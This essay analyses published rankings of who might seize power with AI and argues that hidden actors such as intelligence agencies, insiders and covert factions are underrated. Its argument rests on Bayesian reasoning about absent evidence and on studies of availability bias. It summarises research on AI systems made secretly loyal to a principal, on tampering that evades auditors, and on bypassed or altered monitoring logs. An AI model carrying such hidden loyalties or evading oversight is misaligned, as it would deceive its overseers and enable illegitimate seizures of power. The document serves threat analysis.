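# Underrating hidden and low-visibility actors when ranking AI power concentration threats

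## Who published rankings name as likely to seize power with AI

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power over a state by a person or small group relying on advanced AI. Since 2025, a few researchers have published lists of who might attempt one, and these repeatedly place the heads of leading AI companies, heads of state and senior military officers near the top. These actors are visible because they hold known posts and outsiders can study their resources and statements. Analysts have much less to read about intelligence agencies, junior engineers and factions that organise in secret, and the same publications mention them mostly in subordinate clauses and footnotes. This may be because they are less likely to seize power, or because they are harder to study.

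### Why a handful of people might be enough

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and anyone who plots against a government has to approach people who may refuse or inform. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence on other people. It refers to systems that outperform the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, well beyond anything that existed when the report was written in April 2025.

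Their estimate of the labour involved starts from the computing power the largest AI company might have by 2030, about 10^23 arithmetic operations per second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, so if AI came to match people operation for operation, the company could run the equivalent of one million to ten billion people. Software can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American worker works roughly 1,800, which raises the effective workforce to about 5 million to 50 billion people. The whole world has the equivalent of about 20 million people working full time in research and development, so one company would have between a quarter of that labour and 2,500 times as much. The range spans four orders of magnitude and depends heavily on the assumption that AI would match people operation for operation, but even 5 million workers would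 be a great deal of labour for one person to direct without asking for anyone's consent.

A plotter also wouldn't need a whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. On the civilian side, Rose Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours problem profile for people choosing careers, that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that whoever runs a project of that size has to convince the staff that the work is at least acceptable. Someone using an AI workforce wouldn't have to do this.

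An analyst can compare candidates by means, motive and opportunity: the resources to seize power, the wish to do so, and a situation that permits it. For the chief executive of a leading AI company, the means (models, computing power, staff) and the opportunity (authority over who checks what) are fairly easy to describe. Davidson and colleagues decline to estimate motive. They say in a footnote that they make no claims about how common would-be usurpers are, and that in the likeliest scenarios the person starts out wanting something much more moderate. Their ranking is in effect based on means and opportunity. This is defensible, since nobody can measure ambition from outside, but it leaves the comparison incomplete for any actor whose means are secret.

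### The Forethought ranking and its reasons

Davidson and colleagues rank leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials above other actors, but don't rank the three groups against each other. Each group fits a mechanism they describe. A head of state or a general could replace human personnel with AI systems that openly obey one person, which they call singular loyalty. Company executives and senior officials could keep the strongest AI capabilities to themselves. Davidson and colleagues do rank the actors for the remaining mechanism, which is the most relevant to hidden actors.

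An AI system has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it covertly serve one party's interests. That party is called the principal, a term Kwon and colleagues (2026) also use in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. A military robot with a secret loyalty might pass every security test and then take part in a coup once in service. Davidson and colleagues distinguish a secret loyalty from a trojan, which is a planted reaction to a few rare inputs. They mean a system that pursues its principal's interests flexibly and reliably, even in situations the principal never foresaw.

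The paper ranks leaders within AI projects as the greatest risk for planting a secret loyalty in an AI model, ahead of government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. It argues that in 2025 this would have taken a large amount of technical work in a prominent model, and colleagues would probably have noticed. Once AI systems can do AI research, a chief executive with exclusive access to them could have them do all the work, and there would be fewer human developers to notice anything odd. Executives also have the authority to ask for unmonitored access, on grounds such as productivity or legal liability, and their employees would find it hard to stop them. The loyalty can then spread by itself, because each compromised generation of systems helps to build the next, until later generations are used in government and the armed forces. Outside auditors may not catch it if their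 own AI is weaker than the company's, or if the company withholds the training data and access to the model's internals.

Davidson and colleagues discuss two of the lower-placed groups, government officials and foreign adversaries, in footnotes. They consider officials especially plausible sources of secret loyalties if the state controls AI development so closely that some officials are effectively project executives, with the same access as a chief executive. They are blunter about foreign adversaries than the group's low placement suggests. They think it likely that major powers will have some insiders in each other's top AI projects, and that a few insiders could accomplish a lot with the support of a national cyber offensive and a large research effort. In their security recommendations, they call for defences that hold against the company's most senior people and warn that foreign adversaries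 could hack in to insert loyalties.

Davidson and colleagues considered employees but ranked them below company leaders. Their stated reasons depend on a forecast about access. If several hundred engineers can still freely use automated AI researchers when those systems become good enough to replace a chief executive's accomplices, each engineer could do without accomplices too. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow, because companies will restrict dangerous capabilities even among their own staff and researchers whose work AI has taken over will no longer need the best models. That seems reasonable, but it is a guess about company policy, and the case for ranking leaders above their employees weakens to the extent that the guess is wrong.

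### Later lists

Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, names much the same people in her profile for 80,000 Hours. She writes that secretly loyal military systems could stage a coup on behalf of AI company leaders, foreign adversaries, or parts of the government or military, but does not say which she thinks is most likely. The phrase "parts of" usefully includes factions that act against their own institution. She also writes that most of those who stand to gain from concentrated power are already very powerful, and that powerful people in companies and governments will have reasons to obscure what they are doing.

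Banerjee (2026), in the 20 May post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, is most worried about company leadership and state actors. The reasons for worrying about company leadership resemble Forethought's. Senior executives and technical leads can reach the training infrastructure, use models that lack the usual safeguards, bypass monitoring, and will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over. States are in the top tier because Banerjee expects several of them to have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI research is automated. Including a hidden actor alongside well-known ones counts against any claim that analysts in this field simply overlook hidden actors.

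Banerjee names four groups of principals worth worrying about: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran; senior officials in the United States and allied governments; the leaders of AI companies; and technical insiders with access to the training systems. He counts about 25 high-priority principals, excluding the broad class of insiders. Including all the insiders, whom he treats as low priority, raises the total to between 500 and 2,000. The post doesn't explain how he reached these figures. He uses them to argue that secret loyalties are easier to find than accidental faults in an AI's goals, because the list is short enough for auditors to test a model for loyalty to each person by name.

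The twenty-five places are shared among four adversary states, the United States, its allies and the leading companies, which leaves room for perhaps two or three people from each. A head of government and a defence minister would nearly fill a country's share. There are 20 to 80 times as many insiders as high-priority principals. If the average insider were one-twentieth as likely as the average high-priority principal to plant a loyalty, the two groups would be equally dangerous at the low end of that range, and insiders would be four times as dangerous at the high end. So even if each insider may deserve low priority individually, it doesn't follow that insiders as a group do. A test for loyalty to named principals would also miss a principal nobody thought to name, unless it picked up a more general sign of tampering.

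*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives a different order for attacks that secretly degrade or subvert AI systems used in the United States. It ranks nation-states as the most likely attackers, rates insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely, and adds AI systems with goals of their own as a further threat. Its table lists each attacker's motivation, technical capability and routes of access, which is close to motive, means and opportunity. This order does not contradict Forethought's because it addresses a different question. A foreign state may want to corrupt another country's AI for sabotage or leverage without wanting to govern that country, and this would not be a coup. The paper puts states first partly because they have a proven record of similar operations, such as the Triton malware against industrial control systems. That record is good evidence of capability,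 but it includes only the operations that were discovered.

Banerjee and Aarne also come closer than the others to treating low visibility as an advantage in itself. They scrutinise executives in particular, but add that junior researchers and engineers pose a risk because they handle training pipelines and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their actions attract less attention inside an organisation than an executive's do.

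Shorter lists follow the same pattern. Kwon and colleagues' examples of a principal are an adversary nation-state, an executive at an AI company, "or another powerful actor", a catch-all for everyone else. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), which addresses the narrower question of who might misuse the methods that shape AI behaviour, concentrates on governments and the companies that develop the models. It sets aside outsiders who adapt existing models because their resources and reach are small. Less conspicuous actors appear when writers describe routes to power instead of naming people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists instructions inserted by insiders among the ways to take over an automated army, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), in a passage on "snap coups", describes a backdoor introduced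 through a cyberattack or by a single engineer.

None of these lists names intelligence agencies as a separate candidate for seizing power. Banerjee and Aarne come closest, noting that the insider category overlaps with nation-states when a foreign adversary's intelligence service recruits company staff. They treat a country's own agencies as defenders, recommending that teams from the US intelligence community test the security of AI companies' infrastructure. There may be excellent reasons to give agencies that job, but it would also give them detailed knowledge of the infrastructure's weak points, which a threat list that counts agencies only as defenders leaves out.

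### What can be hidden

From here on, a hidden actor is a person or group that conceals at least one of three things from the people doing the ranking: that it exists, what it can do, or what it wants. It always matters which of these an actor conceals, so the three need separate treatment.

Davidson and colleagues invent a scenario to show their mechanisms working together. In 2030 the US government appoints a Dr Nathan Reeves to run a centralised AI project. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, comes to fear what the Pentagon will do with the technology, and has every later model built to be loyal to him. Outside testers find no sign of this loyalty. In the end combat robots surround the White House. Reeves is a known actor, and any analyst would have put the head of such a project near the top of a list of threats, but he hides his intent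 and, by the end, much of his means. Nobody could have discovered that intent early in the story, because he had not yet formed it.

A famous chief executive with a secret plan is the same kind of case, since the executive is publicly known and only the intent is concealed. The published rankings do discuss concealment at length. Much of the Forethought report deals with loyalties that auditors cannot find, and it includes the possibility that a small group holds far stronger AI than anyone else realises. But the rankings mostly examine concealment by people who are already on the list.

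Large intelligence agencies are publicly known, but their capabilities and current operations are largely secret. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's own journal, calls the consequences of AI for activities such as covert action "profound" but leaves them out, and it makes few claims about present operations of any kind. When a foreign service recruits an engineer, the employer knows the engineer, the job and the access rights, but doesn't know that the engineer is an agent. A covert faction is a group inside one or more institutions that coordinates in secret for its own ends, and it is the only one of these actors whose very existence is hidden. Its members may all have public careers, but the group appears on no organization chart, so nobody can enter it on a list except as part of "all others".

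### The hypothesis and its rival

An actor has some real chance, T, of carrying out an AI-enabled coup, and an analyst estimates that chance as R. The underrating hypothesis is that R divided by T tends to be lower for hidden actors than for visible ones, and that being hidden is the cause. Nobody knows T, so any test has to be indirect.

Stated this way, the hypothesis can be true even if the published order is right. If company leaders are really five times as likely as covert factions to seize power, an analyst who underestimates the factions' chance by half will put the ratio at ten to one, and the leaders will still rank first. The error would reverse the order only if it were larger than the real difference between the groups. But a smaller error can still distort how a government divides its money and attention, or lead auditors to test for loyalty to only 25 people.

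A simpler explanation is that the people on the lists have better access. Someone who controls the training of a leading model and can overrule the security staff is dangerous even if the public has never heard of them. Nearly all the reasons Davidson and colleagues give would still hold if you removed the job titles and kept only the permissions. But access and fame tend to go together, since running a frontier AI company or leading a state brings both. We would therefore expect to see chief executives and presidents at the top of a list whether the analysts judged access well or just wrote down the people they had read about.

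*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) contains a small example of what underrating would look like in practice. A footnote describes researchers who had secretly used AI to try to change people's opinions as an experiment. When they disclosed this, they drew loud protest, but almost no one publicly discussed the obvious implication that well-resourced groups could have been doing the same for worse ends without anybody knowing. This is a single case, and it involves public reaction rather than professional threat assessment, but it clearly shows the error of paying attention only to the actors who become visible when many others have the same means.

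The two explanations predict different rankings for actors with a lot of access and little visibility, such as a deputy who holds the chief executive's permissions, or an agency with classified use of the best models. An analyst guided by access should rank them near the top, while one guided by visibility will put them far down or group them together at the end. The lists so far give mixed evidence. Banerjee ranks states with covert insiders alongside company leaders, but has no entry for domestic intelligence agencies, whose access could be considerable. Even if no such actor has been caught attempting an AI-enabled coup, that would not settle the question, because the strength of that evidence depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that a plot, if it exists, produces a sign that the analyst sees.

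## What follows when no sign of a plot has been seen

For almost every actor on a list of possible usurpers, the analyst has seen no sign of a plot. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a sign would have been if there were a plot. The analyst can calculate how reassuring it is with Bayes' rule, the probability theorem for revising a belief given new evidence.

### How far silence should lower suspicion

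Let p be the analyst's estimate, before looking for signs, of the chance that an actor is plotting. Let d be the detection probability, and f the chance that the same kind of sign turns up when there is no plot. A sign might be a request for unmonitored access to a company's best model, which a plotter would want but an impatient executive might too.

An analyst who has seen nothing is in one of two situations. Either there is a plot and it gave no sign, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is no plot and no false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance of a plot after silence is the first of these divided by their sum:

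p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose two hypothetical actors each start with a 5% chance of plotting. One is a chief executive whom reporters, employees and shareholders watch closely. A plot would probably show, but the scrutiny also turns up innocent things that look bad. The other is a secret agency, about which outsiders rarely learn anything, true or false.

| Actor | Before looking | d | f | After a sign | After silence |
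|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 5% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 17% | 1.3% |
| Secret agency | 5% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 21% | 4.6% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such executives, 50 are plotting, and 40 of those give a sign. Of the 950 who aren't plotting, 190 look suspicious anyway and 760 don't. That leaves 770 executives who show no sign, of whom 10, or 1.3%, are plotting. In a similar group of 1,000 agencies, 976 show no sign, of which 45, or 4.6%, are plotting.

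The formula isn't biased against either actor. If you average the two possible results for either one, weighting each by how often it occurs, you get 5% again. But the analyst learns a lot about the executive and very little about the agency. After a quiet year the agency is about three and a half times as likely to be plotting as the executive, but only because the example gave both the same starting probability. An analyst with good reason to start the executive at 16% would end with the two about equal. The formula can't settle whether company leaders really are better placed to seize power, which is the rival explanation for the published rankings, because that is a claim about p.

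An analyst goes wrong by reading silence the same way for both actors. If the analyst treats the agency's silence like the executive's and marks both down to 1.3%, the agency's chance is too low by a factor of three and a half. A more cautious analyst might draw no conclusion from silence and leave both at 5%. The executive's chance is then nearly four times too high, and the comparison between the two is wrong by exactly as much as before, even though this approach sounds fairer to the hidden actor.

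The cautious analyst is following the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Donald Rumsfeld applied to Iraqi weapons in 2002. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, showed that the motto is false if someone has looked for a sign, wasn't certain beforehand, and was more likely to find the sign if the thing was there than if it wasn't. For example, clean snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying in the cabin covers up any bear tracks, the snow will be clean either way. In the formula, d then equals f, and finding no sign leaves p unchanged.

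Detection probability depends on the observer as well as the actor. A legislative committee with security clearances may have a fair chance of noticing that an agency is misusing its models, while a researcher at a think tank has almost none, so seeing no sign of misuse should reassure the committee more. A lack of signs can even raise suspicion if plotters are quieter than innocent people, so that d is below f. This is possible, since someone planning a coup has reason to be careful, but an analyst needs a reason to believe it other than the lack of signs.

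Stephens mentions that the philosopher Elliott Sober applied this kind of probabilistic reasoning to fossils. Few animals leave fossils, so a missing intermediate form is only weak evidence that no such animal lived. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that researchers who study the distant past do draw conclusions from missing evidence, even though they seldom have high hopes of finding any. Brewer thinks they are right to, because it gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. The objection works against anyone who thinks missing evidence counts only when a find was highly expected, but the formula has no such threshold. A low d just makes the change small. Brewer's practical point still applies, since seeing no sign of a plot at an agency is a better reason to ask what anyone could have seen than to cross the agency off the list.

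### Guessing the chance of a sign

The values of d and f above are made up, and real analysts would have to guess them. People who search for lost ships and aircraft have the same problem, and one of their searches shows how even a careful guess can mislead.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ships listened for 31 days for the beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. After two sonar searches also failed, French accident investigators asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck was most likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team spread 75,000 possible positions over the map and, for each failed search, reduced the weight of every position according to the chance that the search would have found a wreck there. This calculation is the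 same as the silence formula, except that it does not include false alarms.

To estimate d for the beacons, the team assumed that the ships' sensors would detect a working beacon within range 90% of the time. They capped the figure there because makers' and operators' estimates tend to be optimistic. From earlier crashes, they estimated that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving. The chance of detecting at least one beacon was then 92% if the two survived or failed independently, but only 72% if they were mounted so close together that both would survive or both would fail. The team counted the second case three times as heavily as the first and settled on 77%, so they reduced the weight of every position that had been within range of the ships by 77%.

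It seems that neither beacon ever worked, and the wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly, so the silence had moved the estimate away from the right place. The team had doubts about the beacons and drew a second map that ignored them. The wreck was found in a high-probability part of that map in April 2011, after one week of searching. Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have estimated beacon failure and location together. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) adds that the ships would very probably have heard working beacons, so the silence was also evidence that the beacons had failed. On the team's figures, if the wreck was within range and the beacons either both worked or both failed, hearing nothing raised the probability that they had failed from 20% to about 71%.

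An analyst of coups can make the same allowance. Suppose there is a 30% chance that whatever is supposed to expose the executive doesn't work at all, perhaps because the company's access logs are incomplete. Seeing no sign of a plot then lowers the probability of one to 2.6% instead of 1.3%. Even 30% may be too low. Search aircraft looked for floating debris for almost six days without finding any, and Stone and colleagues put a 70% chance on that search having been ineffective for reasons they didn't know.

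The beacons also show why several watchers may be little better than one. Suppose a company's auditors, its security staff and a government inspector each have a 50% chance of noticing a plot. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 87.5%. If all three rely on the same logs and the plotter has altered those logs, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is only 50%. Repeated checks can also add little. Ten quiet years would lower the estimate for the agency from 5% to about 2.2% if each year gave a fresh chance of a sign. But a method of concealment that worked in the first year will probably work in the tenth, in which case the analyst learns little more from ten quiet years than from one.

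Looking for a plot differs from the search for Flight 447 because nobody was trying to hide the wreck. Plotters choose methods that lower d, the chance that an existing plot would be detected. Estimates of d from past cases are also likely to be too high, because they include only the plots that came to light.

### The net and the missing entries

The astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrates this kind of mistake in *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939). He imagines an ichthyologist who studies the sea with a net and concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that many smaller creatures slip through the net. The ichthyologist answers that whatever the net can't catch isn't a fish. A second onlooker suggests examining the net, which would have established the rule about size without any fishing.

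A list of possible usurpers drawn from news archives, company filings and speeches will contain only prominent people. This would be true whether all plotters were prominent or half of them were obscure, so it isn't evidence for either possibility. Studying the people on the list more closely won't help, because the fault is in how they were selected. Historians are unlikely to miss successful coups in the way they miss quietly abandoned plots, however, because anyone who openly takes over a government becomes visible by doing it.

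Statisticians face the same difficulty when data are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when it is safe to ignore the process that caused the gaps, and statisticians still use the three-way classification that came out of it. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an introduction to the classification, illustrates it with a weighing scale. If the battery dies, the readings are lost by chance. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, you can correct for that as long as you know which surface each object stood on. But if the scale fails more often on heavy objects, the readings are missing because of their own values, the average of the rest is too low, and you may have trouble noticing.

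Information about motive is likely to be missing because of what it would reveal, since people who want to seize power have more reason than anyone else to keep quiet about it. For gaps like this, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding out more about the causes or testing how much the result changes under a range of assumptions. Much of an intelligence agency's secrecy comes instead from the kind of organization it is. Agencies classify routine work too, so an analyst can infer little about intent from a secret budget, and it makes sense to compare one agency with another rather than with a listed company.

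An analyst who has seen no sign of a plot shouldn't score the actor's motive as zero. A scheme might score actors from 0 to 10 on means, motive and opportunity and multiply the three. An executive with 8, 3 and 8 would get 192. Suppose an agency has 8 for means and 6 for opportunity, but nobody knows its motive. A zero for motive would make its total zero and put it at the bottom of the list. The executive's 3 would give it 144, and if its motive could be anything from 1 to 6, its total would lie between 48 and 288, so it could rank anywhere from well below the executive to well above. Davidson and colleagues avoid this particular error by not scoring motive for any actor.

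Researchers do make this mistake with real data. A 2019 letter in the journal *Nature* reported that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appears only after societies reach about a million people. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that the underlying database had no information about such beliefs for 490 of the 801 observations (61%), and that the analysis had entered all of these as known absences. When they left the unknown cases out, or filled them in by standard methods, belief in such gods appeared before large societies did. The gaps were mostly in small societies, because a belief needed written evidence to count and most small societies had no writing. In Hawaii, for example, the data show belief in punishing gods starting only when Europeans arrived and wrote about it.

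The researchers retracted their letter. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022) then reported that the letter's main finding survives corrected coding and additional data. The zeros in the first analysis weren't evidence for that finding, though it may be right. Likewise, a blank entry for an agency's motive isn't evidence that the agency has none, though the published threat rankings may be right.

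### Press coverage

Visible actors have the opposite problem, because there is so much to read about them. Enke points out in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) that news outlets report terror attacks but don't run headlines about the days without one. Likewise, reporters write about an executive's alarming remark and ignore a hundred dull ones. With enough reporters listening, even an innocent executive will eventually say something that sounds like a bid for power, which is why f was as high as 0.2 in the example.

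Enke tested whether people allow for what a source leaves out. Participants at the University of Bonn had to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them mainly numbers that agreed with their guess, and they knew it would do this. In one round, participants whose guess agreed with their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, and could work out that the two hidden numbers were below 100, so about 70 on average. The best estimate was 110, while someone who forgot the hidden numbers would say 130. The median answer was 120. In a comparison group, the computer displayed a 70 in place of each hidden number, and the median answer was 110.

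Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help, but an on-screen reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the error by about half. It seems that many participants could do the arithmetic but hadn't thought of the numbers they couldn't see. They were paid small sums to estimate averages, and professional analysts may do better. But the participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show, while nobody has told analysts how the news about AI companies differs from what happens inside them.

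Repetition makes this worse, because many people count retellings of a story as if each were new evidence, as Enke and Zimmermann found in the experiments reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). In the worked example, one sign raises suspicion of the executive from 5% to 17%. If three newspapers report that sign and the analyst treats the reports as three independent signs, suspicion rises to 77%. The amount of coverage is not evidence of a plot if the executive would have received just as much without one.

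### Ranking people and ranking groups

Seeing no sign of a plot also changes how a few prominent people compare, as threats, with the many insiders at AI companies. Each insider may deserve low priority even if the group does not.

Suppose 25 prominent people, about as many as Banerjee's high-priority principals, each have a 0.2% chance of attempting a coup, and 1,000 insiders each have a 0.005% chance. Each prominent person is 40 times as likely to try as each insider, so all 25 come first in a ranking of individuals. But if each person decides independently, the chance that at least one member of the group tries is about 4.9% for both the prominent people (1 − 0.998^25) and the insiders (1 − 0.99995^1000).

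Suppose a year passes with no sign of a plot, and that the prominent people are as easy to watch as the executive in the earlier example and the insiders as hard to watch as the agency. Each prominent person's chance of trying falls to about 0.05%, and their group's falls to 1.2%. Each insider's chance hardly changes, and their group's stays at 4.5%. A prominent person is still about 11 times as likely to try as an insider, so the ranking of individuals is unchanged, but the insiders as a group are now nearly four times as dangerous. Which ranking is more useful depends on the decision. An analyst choosing whom to investigate needs the individual chances. A company deciding whether to require two people to approve every change to a model's training needs the group figure, because the rule covers all 1,000 insiders.

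However, the group figure depends on two uncertain inputs. The number of insiders is assumed here, though statisticians have ways to estimate populations that nobody has fully observed. The chance per person is harder to estimate, and an error in it applies to everyone in the group. If the true chance per person is 0.001%, the group's chance is about 1%, and if it is 0.009%, the group's chance is 8.6%.

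Plotters also may not act independently, since they may respond to the same crisis or recruit each other. Suppose the 1,000 insiders belong to 100 circles of ten, and the members of a circle would only plot together. Each person's chance of trying is still 0.005%, but the chance that anyone tries falls from 4.9% to about 0.5%, because there are 100 separate decisions instead of 1,000. An attempt would involve ten people with ten sets of permissions, so it would probably be more likely to succeed than an attempt by one engineer acting alone.

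## Why people give too little weight to actors not on the list

The calculation for insiders was possible because they had their own entry with a number in it. Many hidden actors have no entry and fall into the catch-all "all others" category, which covers every possibility nobody has named. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people estimate categories like this, using questions about famous names, causes of death and cars that won't start.

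### Judging by what comes to mind

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this habit in *Availability*. They thought it usually worked well, since common things tend to be easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall, and fame is an obvious candidate.

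To test this, they played people recordings of 39 names, one every two seconds. Two of the four lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, such as the senator William Fulbright. The other two had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Afterwards 99 listeners said whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 listeners wrote down all the names they could remember. The average listener remembered about 12 of the famous people but only about 8 of the others, even though each list had one more of the others.

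The two groups on each list differed in size by only one name, so the experiment shows that fame can tip a nearly even comparison, but not how large a real difference it could override. Analysts can also spend more than two seconds on each name and look things up.

Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so analysts have no examples to recall and must imagine them. Tversky and Kahneman found a bias in judgments made this way. They asked people how many different committees of a given size could be formed from a group of ten. There are as many committees of eight as of two (45), because choosing eight members is the same as choosing two to leave out. But people's estimates fell as the committees got larger, presumably because pairs are easier to picture. A coup by a chief executive is also easy to picture, since the company, its computers and its reporting lines are public knowledge. An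 analyst trying to picture a coup by an unknown faction has almost nothing to work with, and may mistake that for a sign that such a coup is unlikely.

### Causes of death and the news

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) looked at whether news coverage has the same effect as fame. The researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The average estimate was 688 for tornadoes, which killed about 90 people a year, and 2,138 for diabetes, which killed 38,950. Part of each error came from a general tendency to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. After allowing for that, the tornado estimate was still 1.8 times the expected number, and the diabetes estimate was only about a third of the expected number.

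*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a count of the deaths reported in a local newspaper during alternate months of a year. The newspaper reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and none from diabetes. It also reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide killed more people. The number of deaths in the papers correlated at about 0.70 with the number people guessed. *Facts vs. Fears* adds that the influence could run the other way, because editors may cover what their readers already worry about.

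Warning people about the problem didn't help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed students 19 earlier answers that were badly wrong and asked for better ones. Some of the students first read an explanation of how publicity and memorable deaths distort such guesses. On average, they improved on 53.8% of the earlier answers, compared with 52.4% for students who hadn't read it. Enke's on-screen reminder worked much better, but his participants could work out the hidden numbers once they thought of them, whereas the students had no way to work out how many people die of diabetes. An analyst who remembers to consider intelligence agencies is in much the same position as the students.

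The causes-of-death study has become a standard illustration of availability, but its best-known conclusion, that people overestimate dramatic deaths and underestimate quiet ones, has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles for later studies that measured both people's estimates and media coverage for the same causes of death. He found two, one German and one Swiss, and reanalysed them together with the original. In all three, the media gave dramatic deaths too much coverage relative to their frequency, but people's estimates showed the expected bias only in the original. Across the three studies, the data were about seven times as likely if people misjudged both kinds of death alike as if they didn't.

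Deaths among people the participants knew predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did. Pachur suggests that people notice where their examples come from and discount those from less useful sources. If so, experienced analysts may well discount headlines about AI executives too. They would then rely more on examples from people they know, and an AI safety researcher probably knows engineers at AI companies but nobody who runs covert operations. This could make them better at judging insiders but not agencies.

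Pachur measured people's estimates of how often things happen, and he says his results don't contradict the evidence that the media influence which issues the public thinks about. Analysts who rank possible usurpers mostly choose whom to discuss rather than estimate frequencies, and news coverage could affect that choice even if they would give sensible estimates for any actor they were asked about.

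### The car that won't start

The experiment closest to a list with an "others" line is a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein. It used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. The researchers asked people to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to divide the delays among the causes on a diagram. The full diagram had six named branches listing specific faults, and a seventh labelled "all other problems". Two more groups saw diagrams with three of the six named branches missing. The researchers told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

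If removing branches made no difference to people's beliefs, the removed branches' share should have moved to "all other problems". The table shows what happened when the researchers removed the starting system, the ignition system and mischief (such as vandalism). The last column is calculated from the first by deleting those three branches and scaling up the rest to total 100%.

| Cause | Full diagram (93 people) | Short diagram (29 people) | Full diagram, rescaled |
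|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | removed |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |

"All other problems" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. It gained about 6 of the 39 percentage points it should have, or 16%. The answers are very close to the rescaled figures, which are what you would expect if people never thought of the missing causes.

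A further 26 people saw a diagram without the battery, the fuel system and the engine. They put 22.7% under "all other problems" when it should have been 61.1%. Only 28% of the missing share was moved to that category. They may have done a little better because a flat battery is hard to forget. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all. If the same happens with lists of possible usurpers, a short list could lead readers to lower their estimate of the total risk and to assign too much of it to the actors listed.

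The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen saw the full diagram and gave "all other problems" 6.0%. Sixteen saw the diagram without the starting, ignition and mischief branches and gave it 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as everyone else. That seems a bit harsh, because about 41% of the missing share went to "all other problems", compared with 16% for the lay people who saw the same diagram. But these are small groups, and even the mechanics put more than half of the missing share elsewhere.

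Similarly, in an experiment reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still didn't fully allow for missing branches. Unlike analysts of AI-enabled coups, mechanics find out what was wrong when they repair a car, so over 15 years they learn how often the cause is something unusual.

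The researchers didn't know why cars really fail to start, so "should" in these comparisons means only what would match people's answers to the full diagram. Seeing a branch for mischief may have led people to give mischief too much weight, in which case the answers to the short diagram were more accurate on that point. Either way, the experiment shows that people's answers depend heavily on which causes someone has chosen to list, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a published ranking.

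### Why the missing share goes astray

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) distinguishes availability, ambiguity and credibility as possible explanations. These explanations have quite different implications for lists of possible usurpers.

If availability is the explanation, people don't think of the missing causes, and this affects the analyst who writes the list as much as its readers. If the explanation is credibility, readers trust whoever drew the diagram and assume that anything left out can't matter much. The analyst would not make this error and could even have good reasons for leaving an actor out, but readers would treat the omission as a finding whether or not the analyst had looked into it.

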